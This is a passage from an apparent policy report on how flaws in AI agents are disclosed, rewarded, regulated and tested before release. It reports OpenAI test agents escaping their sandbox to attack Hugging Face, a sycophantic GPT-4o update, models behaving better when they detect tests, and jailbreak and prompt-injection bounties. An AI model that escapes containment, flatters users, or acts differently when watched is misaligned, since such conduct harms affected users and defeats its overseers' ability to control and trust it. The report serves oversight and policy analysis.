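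The standard report now exists as FLARE-AI, a free tool that Longpre and colleagues designed after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A reporter must answer six questions and can answer up to 30. The tool then produces one machine-readable report, which it can send to many recipients. It does not keep copies, because a central store of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers. Zhu and colleagues released the tool as a demonstration on July 1, 2026, when only a few organisations had agreed to receive its reports. Nobody has yet measured whether it brings in more reports or speeds up repairs.

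Shared disclosure has made less progress because of non-disclosure agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic both require one from researchers who join their bounties for jailbreaks related to biological weapons. Anthropic forbids participants to reveal jailbreaks without its consent, even ones it has already fixed. Secrecy makes sense before a repair, since a published jailbreak could help someone make a weapon, but it is harder to justify afterwards. In conventional security, researchers used to stay silent for only a few months, which put pressure on the company to repair the flaw, and they could meanwhile warn others who shared it. An indefinite ban removes that pressure.

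Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose keeping full prompts and harmful outputs secret but letting researchers describe their work in general terms after the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. They would also let researchers warn governments and other developers at any time. Both have reported jailbreaks themselves, so they know the reporting system well but have a stake in changing it. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI evidence of a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

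Outside pressure seems to help make flaw reporting more open. After the government's order against Fable 5, Anthropic opened a channel for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks. Finders don't have to sign a non-disclosure agreement and can tell other affected companies, but Anthropic does not pay them. Its programme for biological threats stayed closed, although the possible harm is at least as serious.

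### What the bounty programmes pay for

A bug bounty is a payment to an outsider for a valid report. The table compares the main programmes for AI flaws at four companies. Anthropic's terms come from its security policy and its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. Google announced its terms in October 2025, as reported in SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. The top payment for Microsoft's Copilot assistant comes from Windows Central's *Microsoft pays security researchers $20M following AI-backed surge in bug reports*.

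| Programme | What qualifies | Main exclusions | Top payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, safety | Hijacked agents, leaked data and other agent actions that could cause material harm | Jailbreaks, except in occasional private programmes | No amount in its announcement |
| Anthropic, model safety | New universal jailbreaks that reveal detailed information on biological threats | Narrower jailbreaks and ordinary security holes | $35,000 |
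| Anthropic, security | Holes in its infrastructure and code, including Claude Code | Jailbreaks, harmful content and false statements by models | No general maximum in its policy |
| Google, AI products | Security holes and some forms of abuse | Jailbreaks and harmful content | $20,000 |
| Microsoft, Copilot | Flaws of at least moderate severity that occur in the latest version | Flaws below moderate severity | $30,000 |

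These programmes mostly reward finders who demonstrate an attack. GitHub, for instance, pays for a report that hidden text can influence Copilot's output only if the finder shows a concrete result, such as access to someone else's data. OpenAI's programme is broader, since it can also reward reports of harmful agent actions that fit none of its listed categories. All of these programmes are poorly suited to reports that an agent regularly gives bad medical advice.

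Payments vary widely even for serious flaws. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a biological jailbreak but paid Guan $100 for a flaw it rated 9.4 out of 10. Under its current policy, a report that leads only to a warning in the documentation earns $100, which may explain the sum. Outside buyers sometimes offer more. Mozilla's programme 0DIN buys flaws in agents made by other companies, including OpenAI's Atlas and Microsoft's Copilot, and offers $5,000 to $15,000 for one that lets an attacker run commands.

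Google had paid more than $430,000 for reports of flaws in its AI products by October 2025. It paid far more, $17.1 million, for reports of flaws of every kind in 2025, according to ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026). Microsoft paid over $20 million for 2,531 reports on all its products in the year to June 2026, or about $7,900 a report, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges* (2026).

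Fixers have fewer rewards of this kind. Google's Patch Rewards Program pays outsiders who improve the security of its open-source projects, but an outsider cannot repair a model whose weights only its developer holds.

### The flood of AI-written reports

Language models have made it easy to write a convincing report about a flaw that does not exist. The project behind curl, a popular data-transfer tool, stopped paying bounties in January 2026 after what curl's creator, Daniel Stenberg, called an "explosion in AI slop reports". Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports* reports that submissions to the bounty company Bugcrowd more than quadrupled in three weeks in March, and that most were false or low-quality. The software company Nextcloud paused its bounty programme in April.

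Google tightened its rules in March, after receiving reports that described imaginary ways to trigger a flaw or real mistakes in code that could never run. This didn't solve the problem, and on October 1 Google stopped accepting reports of flaws in its open-source products (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). It said that the "vast majority" of automated submissions were invalid and promised an update in early 2027. Its programmes for AI products and cloud services were separate.

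Someone has to check every false report. If one report in 20 is genuine and each report takes two hours to check, reviewers spend 40 hours for every real flaw before anyone begins to fix it. The real flaws that AI finds also take work. Google's own agent PageBreak has found more than 500 security holes of one common type in the company's web applications, according to *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026). GrapheneOS, which makes a security-focused version of Android, says the number of AI discoveries has overwhelmed Google and affected how it handles Android fixes.

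The number of researchers Microsoft paid for reporting flaws rose from 344 to 562 in a year, helped by AI-assisted reporting and a wider range of eligible products. Their average earnings fell from about $49,000 to $36,000 because total payments grew more slowly than the number of researchers.

Companies can respond by demanding better proof. Anthropic requires a working demonstration and may close AI-written reports that are false or purely theoretical. Requiring a demonstration works well for security flaws that can be reproduced reliably, but it makes reporting harder for a user who has seen an agent do something harmful once and cannot make it happen again.

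### When a repair pays

The developer decides whether to repair a reported flaw, but may bear little of the harm it causes. Suppose a fault affects one in 100,000 of an agent's 10 million monthly sessions, or 100 cases a month. Each case costs the developer $200 in refunds, support and lost customers, and the user $5,000. The repair costs $150,000.

The developer loses $20,000 a month to the fault, so the repair takes 7.5 months to pay for itself. Users lose $500,000 a month, so for society the repair is worth its cost within about nine days. If the developer plans to replace the faulty version in six months, repairing it now would save the developer only $120,000, so the developer has a financial reason to wait. Users would lose $3 million in the meantime.

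The time *T*, in months, that the developer takes to recover its money is

*T* = *C* / [*n* × (*d* + *s* × *h*)]

where *C* is the cost of the repair, *n* is the number of cases a month, *d* is the developer's own loss per case, *h* is the user's loss and *s* is the share of the user's loss that the developer has to pay. In the example *s* is zero. If legal liability makes the developer pay for a tenth of users' losses, the time falls from 7.5 months to 2.1. At half, it falls to 17 days. The share depends on more than the law, because many victims will not know that the agent caused their loss, or will not find it worth suing.

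The developer's own loss, *d*, depends on how easily customers can leave and whether they can get refunds. A business that has built its work around one agent may stay despite a serious fault. Staff incentives can also delay a repair. A team rewarded for new features or more usage has little reason to spend a month fixing a fault that affects 100 people, even if the repair would benefit the company as a whole.

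For some faults *d* is negative, meaning that the developer gains from them. A developer that sells tokens can earn more from an agent that wastes them, at least until customers notice the higher bills. Flattery is more troubling because users may enjoy it and rate the answers highly, as happened with GPT-4o. The company's measurements then show the fault as an improvement and its repair as a regression. Repairing such faults is unprofitable however many cases occur, unless the calculation includes other people's losses.

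Concern for its reputation can give a developer a reason to fix a flaw. If the threat of publication raised the developer's loss in the example to $1,000 a case, the repair would pay for itself in six weeks. But a developer that fears bad publicity may also understate a flaw's severity or try to keep it secret. Liability can encourage concealment too. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a warning from legal scholars that a developer's written record of a risk could later help plaintiffs prove negligence. The developer may then prefer not to acknowledge a report at all, and would have more reason not to if it were liable only for flaws it knew about.

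A bounty helps by getting the flaw reported sooner. If the developer in the example will repair the fault as soon as it learns of it, a report one month earlier saves users $500,000 but the developer only $20,000. A developer that counts only its own losses would offer at most $20,000 to get the report a month earlier. Making it liable for a tenth of users' losses would raise that limit to $70,000.

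Even that may not attract someone to search for the fault. If the fault appears at random and each test session costs ten cents, the 300,000 sessions needed for a good chance of seeing it would cost $30,000. The finder would still have to show that the fault was real, and it would not qualify under a 50% rule like the one OpenAI applies to prompt injections. The developer can search more cheaply because it can look through records of past sessions.

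## Legal duties to fix flaws and liability for leaving them

A developer that bears little of the harm from a flaw has little financial reason to repair it. The law can require the developer to repair the flaw, pay for the damage, or report the flaw so that others can protect themselves. Lawmakers have passed rules of all three kinds, but most of those that would require repairs to AI agents do not apply until late 2027 or 2028.

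The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (2024) covers security flaws in software and devices. The AI Act covers risky uses of AI, and the revised Product Liability Directive covers compensation for people harmed by defective products. In the United States, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, but neither requires a repair. Where the table gives two figures for a European fine, the higher one is the maximum.

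| Law | Who is bound | Trigger | Deadline | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Manufacturers of software and connected devices | An attacker exploits a flaw, or a severe security incident occurs | Warning in 24 hours, details in 72 | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, from December 2027 | Applies since September 11, 2026 |
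| Cyber Resilience Act, repair | The same | The manufacturer learns of a vulnerability | Without delay | The same | Applies from December 11, 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers | The system breaks the Act's rules, or a serious incident occurs | Correct immediately; report in 2 to 15 days | €15 million or 3% of turnover for failing to correct | Applies from December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 |
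| AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | Providers of the most capable models | A serious incident | Without undue delay | €15 million or 3% of turnover | Applies since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 |
| Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers, including software developers | A defect injures someone or damages private property or data | Victims have three years to sue | Full compensation | Covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026 |
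| SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation, for large developers | Applies since January 1, 2026 |
| RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | A similar incident | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Applies from January 1, 2027 |

### Security holes

From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to repair vulnerabilities and supply free security updates for a support period that reflects how long people can expect to use the product. The period must last at least five years unless the expected use is shorter. Buyers must be able to see the end date at the time of purchase. Five years is a long time for AI models, and Anthropic, for example, retires its models on about 60 days' notice. A developer might argue that people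 don't expect to use an agent for that long, but the European Commission can set a minimum for a type of product if manufacturers choose periods that are too short.

A manufacturer that has released a substantially modified version may stop patching older ones, provided that users can move to the new version free of charge and without extra costs to adapt their hardware and software. A deployer that has pinned an older version may need weeks to rewrite its prompts and test the new version. It is unclear whether that work counts as a cost of adapting its software. If it does, the manufacturer must keep patching the pinned version.

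The act also requires security updates to install automatically by default where this suits the product, but users must be able to opt out of or postpone them. Manufacturers must separate security updates from new features where technically feasible, which would help a deployer that wants a security fix but not a new model.

The reporting duties have applied since September 2026. A manufacturer that learns of an attack exploiting a flaw in its product must warn a national computer-security team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, within 24 hours. It must describe the flaw and any countermeasures within 72 hours, and send a final report within 14 days of having a fix. It must also inform affected users, and the national team can do so if the manufacturer is too slow. The manufacturer must file similar reports after a severe incident, even if no flaw is known. Such incidents would include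 attackers inserting malicious code into a product, as happened with Amazon Q in 2025.

Manufacturers do not have to give the 24-hour warning when a researcher demonstrates a flaw, because the duty depends on a real attack. The prompt injections that Aonan Guan reported to Anthropic, Google and GitHub would therefore not have required one. But from December 2027 manufacturers must publish information about a vulnerability once they have released a fix, so staying silent about such flaws, as these companies did, could become unlawful.

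Whether the act covers an agent depends on how its maker supplies it. A coding agent that users install on their own computers is a software product. The model on the developer's servers counts as part of that product if the developer built the model service and the agent cannot work without it. If a start-up sells an installed agent that calls another company's model, the model service is probably outside the act, because the start-up is not responsible for its design. The start-up must still take care when choosing and integrating components.

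An agent available only through a website is also generally outside the Cyber Resilience Act. Another EU law, the NIS2 Directive, regulates how cloud service providers protect their networks but does not set a support period for each product. The Cyber Resilience Act has no special rule for agents, so regulators will have to apply its general definitions case by case.

### Harmful behaviour under the AI Act

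An agent can do harm without being attacked. For example, a recruitment agent might start rejecting older applicants after an update. The European Commission advises businesses that the AI Act's rules for AI systems and general-purpose models apply to agents, although the Act has no separate category for them. The Act classifies recruitment as high-risk, along with other uses such as credit scoring and law enforcement.

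The provider of a high-risk system must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. If the provider has reason to think that the system breaks the Act's rules, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, and inform deployers. The provider must also report serious incidents, generally within 15 days, but within 10 days for a death and two for disruption of critical infrastructure. A serious incident is one that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must first tell the provider. The provider of the recruitment agent could therefore have to report the agent's age discrimination as well as correct it.

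The EU's 2026 Digital Omnibus postponed these duties for high-risk systems, so none of them applied to such systems in December 2026. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), they will apply from December 2, 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The Omnibus also put the European Commission's AI Office in charge of systems whose provider developed the underlying model. The office will receive the serious-incident reports for those systems.

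Developers of models that the EU classifies as posing systemic risk already have a narrower duty to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, along with possible corrective measures. The Commission can consider a model's autonomy and use of tools when deciding on this classification. This brings some powerful agents under supervision through their models, but the duty does not cover an ordinary fault in a deployer's prompt or tools. Most agents may never face the high-risk duties either, since the Commission estimated when drafting the Act that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements.

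### Paying for the harm

The EU's Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that its manufacturer was careless. Member countries must write it into national law by December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product however customers receive it, so it covers an agent that runs entirely on a developer's servers.

A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. The directive removes that defence if the defect came from an update under the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. A developer that could have repaired a dangerous agent and did not may therefore have to pay for the harm, although the directive does not oblige anyone to issue updates.

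A developer could resist a claim if it supplied a safe update and the owner did not install it, for example because a deployer stayed on a pinned version. The victim might then have to sue the deployer under ordinary national law. The developer of a hosted agent that updates automatically cannot make this argument.

Courts must also consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. According to the directive's introductory text, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. A developer therefore cannot escape liability just by showing that an agent learned dangerous behaviour after release. The developer may have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but if the product stays under the developer's control, knowledge gained after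 release counts too.

Victims rarely have the records needed to explain why an agent failed. If a victim presents a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the developer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The developer can try to rebut each presumption.

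The directive lets individuals claim only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used solely for work, and loss or corruption of data never used for work. They cannot claim for a purely financial loss, such as when an agent sends $5,000 to the wrong account. If the users' losses in the earlier repair example were of this kind, the directive would leave *s*, the share the developer must pay, at zero. Businesses cannot use the directive to claim for their own losses either. The Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make it easier to sue over harm caused by AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

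### Incident reports in California and New York

SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Only those with annual revenue above $500 million face penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* notes that developers report to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, not to the public.

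The law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers loss of control of a model, or theft or alteration of its weights, if this causes death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Finally, it covers a model deceiving its developer to evade controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, except in tests designed to provoke such deception.

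In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. The models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions. KQED reported that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack because the incident fell outside the law's definition. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, still considers it strong but says the work is unfinished.

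The RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Since amendments in 2026, its definition of an incident has been close to California's, and the shorter deadline does not help if an incident falls outside that definition. Illinois has passed a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

Congress could replace these state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a House draft that would override them temporarily. In July, representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set uniform national rules for incident reports and independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported on a Senate draft that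 goes further. It would override state laws and give AI companies a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Depending on its wording, that duty could cover known flaws that a developer leaves unfixed.

Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by mid-November. An executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an order cannot repeal them, so California's reporting duty still applies.

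### A recall by software update

American car law shows how compulsory repair can work for software. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must notify the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) within five working days and repair the defect free of charge. If the manufacturer refuses, NHTSA can order a recall after giving it a chance to respond.

NHTSA began investigating Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, in 2021 after cars using it crashed into stationary emergency vehicles. It found that the system might not do enough to keep drivers attentive. Tesla disagreed, but in December 2023 it agreed, without a formal order from NHTSA, to recall 2,031,220 vehicles, nearly all those it had sold in the United States. Tesla made the repair through an over-the-air software update with more prominent warnings and further checks on drivers' attention.

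In April 2024, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the repair worked. Its staff tested updated cars and examined reports of crashes, 20 of which involved cars that had received the update. NHTSA noted that part of the repair required owners to opt in, and that drivers could easily reverse it. The 20 crashes do not prove that the update failed, since cars with a safer system can still crash. Measuring the update's effect would require comparing crash rates for similar driving before and after the repair.

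NHTSA knew which cars the recall covered, received crash reports and could test the update itself. Regulators would need comparable information to check repairs to agents, but nobody has a register of which deployers use which version of an agent. A hosted agent would be easier to repair than a car because the developer can change every copy at once. However, outsiders would find it harder to obtain the old version for comparison.

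### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI had missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents were escaping the test environment. It also states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

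The state accuses OpenAI of unfair competition, partly for misleading the public about its safeguards, and of creating a public nuisance, a condition that endangers the community. It wants civil penalties, an injunction and an abatement order, which would require OpenAI to remove the hazard and could in effect force it to repair its testing systems. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

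The case will test whether old, general laws can fill a gap in SB 53. It may reveal less about flaws in agents already on sale, since OpenAI was testing experimental models with safeguards deliberately removed. A suit that Florida filed in June is more relevant to those flaws. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), the suit accuses OpenAI of negligence and also claims strict liability, which does not depend on carelessness. Florida seeks damages and up to $10,000 per violation. Both cases are pending.

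### Whether liability leads firms to hide flaws

One objection to liability is that it may encourage concealment, as described earlier. California alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. If that is true, OpenAI withheld evidence once it faced legal action, but this doesn't show whether it would have been more open without that threat.

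General Motors is a clearer case. Its engineers knew for about a decade that some ignition switches could slip and shut off the engine, which also disabled the airbags. In 2006 an engineer approved a stronger switch without changing its part number, which made the repair hard to detect. The threat of lawsuits had not made the company open about the defect, but a lawsuit helped expose it when an expert working for a dead driver's family compared old and new switches. GM recalled about 2.6 million cars in 2014, and its compensation fund linked the defect to 124 deaths.

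Lawmakers can reduce the incentive to hide flaws. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, reporting a flaw does not in itself increase a company's liability. The Product Liability Directive makes it riskier to withhold evidence, because a court will then presume a defect, but this works only if a victim suspects the product and sues. Neither rule does much about a developer that avoids looking for flaws.

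Another objection is that firms will withdraw useful products. In the earlier repair example, the flaw cost users $500,000 a month across 10 million sessions, or five cents a session. If people gain more than that from an average session, withdrawing the agent would hurt them more than leaving the flaw in place. But the repair cost $150,000, or 1.5 cents a session over one month, so a developer liable for the full loss would usually do better to repair the agent than to withdraw it. A small developer with 10,000 sessions a month would pay $15 a session for the same repair over one month, and might well close.

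Without liability, however, users continue to bear the harm from flaws that developers choose not to fix. Liability might drive some small products off the market, which is a reason to scale the duties to a company's size, but a weak reason to exempt large developers that can afford the repairs. Nobody has measured how liability affects repairs to AI agents, because most of the European duties have not yet taken effect.

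### Flaws and agents that the law misses

Free open-source projects have few legal duties to repair their software. The Cyber Resilience Act exempts projects that do not make money from their software. Foundations and companies that give such projects sustained support must have a security policy and report some attacks, but they cannot be fined. The Product Liability Directive also excludes free software supplied outside commercial activity. This exclusion protects volunteers from ruinous claims, but it may leave an agent's users with nobody to hold responsible.

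A company that builds free software into a commercial product takes on more responsibility. It must repair a vulnerable component, report the vulnerability to its maintainers and share the code for any fix it develops. One company's repair can therefore help everyone who uses the project, but people who downloaded the agent directly must still install the fix themselves.

The law protects users less consistently against bad behaviour that is not a security hole. An agent that wastes tokens, flatters its users or often books the wrong flight may break none of the safety laws described here. Under EU consumer law, sellers must keep individuals' digital services in line with the contract and supply the necessary updates, but business customers depend mainly on their own contracts.

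When a developer closes, there may be nobody left who can fix its agents. The Cyber Resilience Act requires the developer to warn regulators and, as far as possible, users before it stops operating, but not to find a successor or publish its code. A hosted agent stops when its servers do, so customers lose the service but its flaws are no longer a danger. An installed agent can keep running with flaws that nobody will patch. A victim may be able to sue an importer or the maker of a defective component instead of the developer. If no solvent company is liable, the Product Liability Directive allows, but does not require, EU countries to compensate victims from public or industry schemes.

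## Testing an update before release

The law can require a developer to repair a flaw, but a repair can cause a regression, so developers test updates before releasing them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes four kinds of test the company used for ChatGPT in spring 2025 and explains how an update that flattered users was released despite all four. Anthropic relied on similar checks for Claude Code, and in 2026 it had to explain three faults that the checks had not prevented.

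### From fixed test sets to trials on users

A fixed test set is a stored collection of tasks with a way of scoring the answers. The developer runs the old and new versions on it and compares their scores. This works well for abilities that are easy to score, such as mathematics and coding, but the average can rise even when an update breaks many tasks. If an update fixes 40 tasks out of 500 and breaks 35 others, the score rises by one percentage point, but a customer who depended on those 35 is worse off. For this reason *AgentDevel* (2026), a method of improving agents through a series of releases, counts newly passed and newly failed tasks separately. These counts need to be compared with the changes seen when the old version is simply rerun. At the 13% rate of change that Liu and Han found in such reruns, 65 tasks out of 500 would change without any update.

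An agent can also become less reliable while its average success rate stays the same. Bjarnason and colleagues ran a coding agent ten times on the same set of software repairs. The agent solved 34.4% of the repairs on an average attempt, but they estimated that it would solve only 15.5% five times in a row. A business that lets an agent work unsupervised may care more about the second number.

Developers need to test the whole agent, not just its model. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) compared six models with and without a harness. The harness raised sycophancy, or excessive flattery and agreement, by 12.8 percentage points overall.

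Some teams use test scores to automate the release decision. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes a system that tested each build of one application and returned a verdict of promote, hold or roll back. In four weeks of trials, the system flagged two builds for rollback, and both had severe regressions. An automatic verdict makes a bad score harder to excuse, but it covers only the qualities the team chose to measure.

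In 2025, the tests that could block a launch at OpenAI were its safety tests. These mostly covered harm by malicious users and, for the most advanced models, included help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. OpenAI also tested for false statements and deception, but used those results mainly to track progress. A model could therefore become less honest without failing a test that would stop its release.

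Experienced staff also test the new version by talking to it and judging how it behaves. This is expert trial use, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". The staff know the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should act. They can notice faults that no test covers, but they see only a small sample of conversations, and their tastes differ. In April 2025, OpenAI could release an update despite their objections.

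The last stage was an A/B test, in which a small group of users gets the new version while others keep the old one. OpenAI compares their ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they use the product. A canary release also starts with a small group, but it is meant to limit the damage from a version the developer has already decided to release. An A/B test uses real requests and can involve enough people to detect small differences, but it measures what users like, which may differ from what is good for them.

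### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards OpenAI uses in training to make some answers more likely than others. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made the sycophancy worse.

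The new version did well on the fixed test sets, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. No release test measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the good results and launched the update, a decision it later admitted was "the wrong call".

In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report, from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, that engineers made many candidate versions of an update. One called HH stood out in the A/B test because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user, and three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss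 the sycophancy. OpenAI, by contrast, says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing.

The A/B test was unlikely to catch this fault because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that OpenAI had added to the training. A larger test would only have measured users' approval more precisely.

The case shows the value of following up a vague complaint with a specific test, which was feasible because Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. It doesn't show that expert testers should have a veto. OpenAI has not published how often its testers object to versions that turn out well, and a veto that stopped many good updates would also delay fixes.

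Users began complaining immediately. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see there was a problem, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. The restored version, from March, was also too sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the "last couple of" updates had caused the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company kept the March version because it was better at mathematics, science and coding.

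OpenAI's statements also differ somewhat on the cause. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, as saying that the update launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". If so, the prompt was partly at fault and OpenAI could change it overnight, but it had to replace the model to fix the rest.

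### Which promises OpenAI kept

OpenAI promised to block launches over problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality traits, even when A/B test results look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers and sometimes run an "alpha" trial with volunteers. It said it would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The new tests are the easiest to confirm. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it published sycophancy scores and reported that, in early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. In October, it added emotional reliance on the chatbot and non-suicidal mental-health emergencies to its standard safety tests for future releases.

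OpenAI has also started testing new models on real conversations, using a method described in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). OpenAI removes the old model's last answer from recent conversations and has the candidate model write a new one. Software then counts the undesirable answers. In a study of about 1.3 million conversations, OpenAI used this method to predict how often 20 kinds of bad behaviour would occur after release. The median error was a factor of 1.5, though the worst predictions were off by a factor of about ten. OpenAI piloted the check before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026.

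Replayed conversations are harder for models to recognise as tests than fixed test sets are. This matters because a model that behaves better when it detects a test could pass and then misbehave in use. GPT-5.2 identified nearly all the tasks in traditional test sets as tests, but only 5.1% of replayed conversations, close to the 5.4% of real conversations it mistook for tests. For coding agents, OpenAI has a second model imitate the tools' responses so that the replay cannot repeat real actions. When the second model had enough information about the original session, another model could not tell the imitation from a real session.

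The sycophancy of April 2025 was so common that replaying conversations would probably have exposed it, if the software was set up to detect it. The method cannot measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Old conversations also cannot show how people will use a new model's abilities.

OpenAI has been less consistent about announcing limitations. Its *Model Release Notes* list known limitations for a voice update in June 2025, but not for the four updates to its Instant models between February and May 2026. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened the time GPT-5.2 spent thinking at two settings and accidentally shortened it at a third. The notes did not mention these changes until February 4, when OpenAI corrected the mistake.

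No alpha trial appears in the notes, which run to August 2026. Outsiders can't easily tell whether bad behaviour has blocked a launch, because unlaunched versions have no release notes. The commercial pressure remained. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the new, safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

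### Three faults in Claude Code

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become worse. On April 23, Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes, none of which altered the model's weights.

| Change | Release | Repair | Why it got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 | April 7 | Tests showed slightly worse results, but Anthropic thought the extra speed was worth it |
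| Deletion of old reasoning from idle sessions | March 26 | April 10 | The bug appeared only after a session had been idle for over an hour |
| Word limits in the system prompt | April 16 | April 20 | The tests before release showed no loss |

The first change was an error of judgement, because Anthropic's tests had detected the lower quality. After users complained, the company made the effort setting more visible, but most people kept the default.

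The second change was meant to make idle sessions resume faster by deleting the model's earlier reasoning once. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn. Claude kept working but had less and less record of why it had taken its earlier steps, so it became forgetful and repetitive. The bug passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and trial use by Anthropic's staff. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, and Anthropic took over a week to find the cause.

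Anthropic later ran its automated code reviewer on the faulty change. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had access to all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not. Such reviews matter more as agents write more of the software. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that by October 2026 Claude was writing about 90% of the Claude Code team's code, and that one proposed change had gone through more than 50 rounds of review overnight. Repeated reviews help less if the reviewer is missing the same code each time.

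The third change was an instruction to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and most final answers to 100 words or fewer. Anthropic tested it internally for several weeks and released it alongside Opus 4.7. During the later investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests and removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, a method called ablation. One of the tests showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

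The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first could not distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and its own tests did not reproduce the problems.

Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and continues to use ablation. It wants more of its staff to use the public version, because many had been using a different one. It will also add a waiting period and a gradual release for changes that might make the agent less capable. These controls should help with faults like the second and third, but less with faults like the first, where Anthropic knew of the loss and accepted it.

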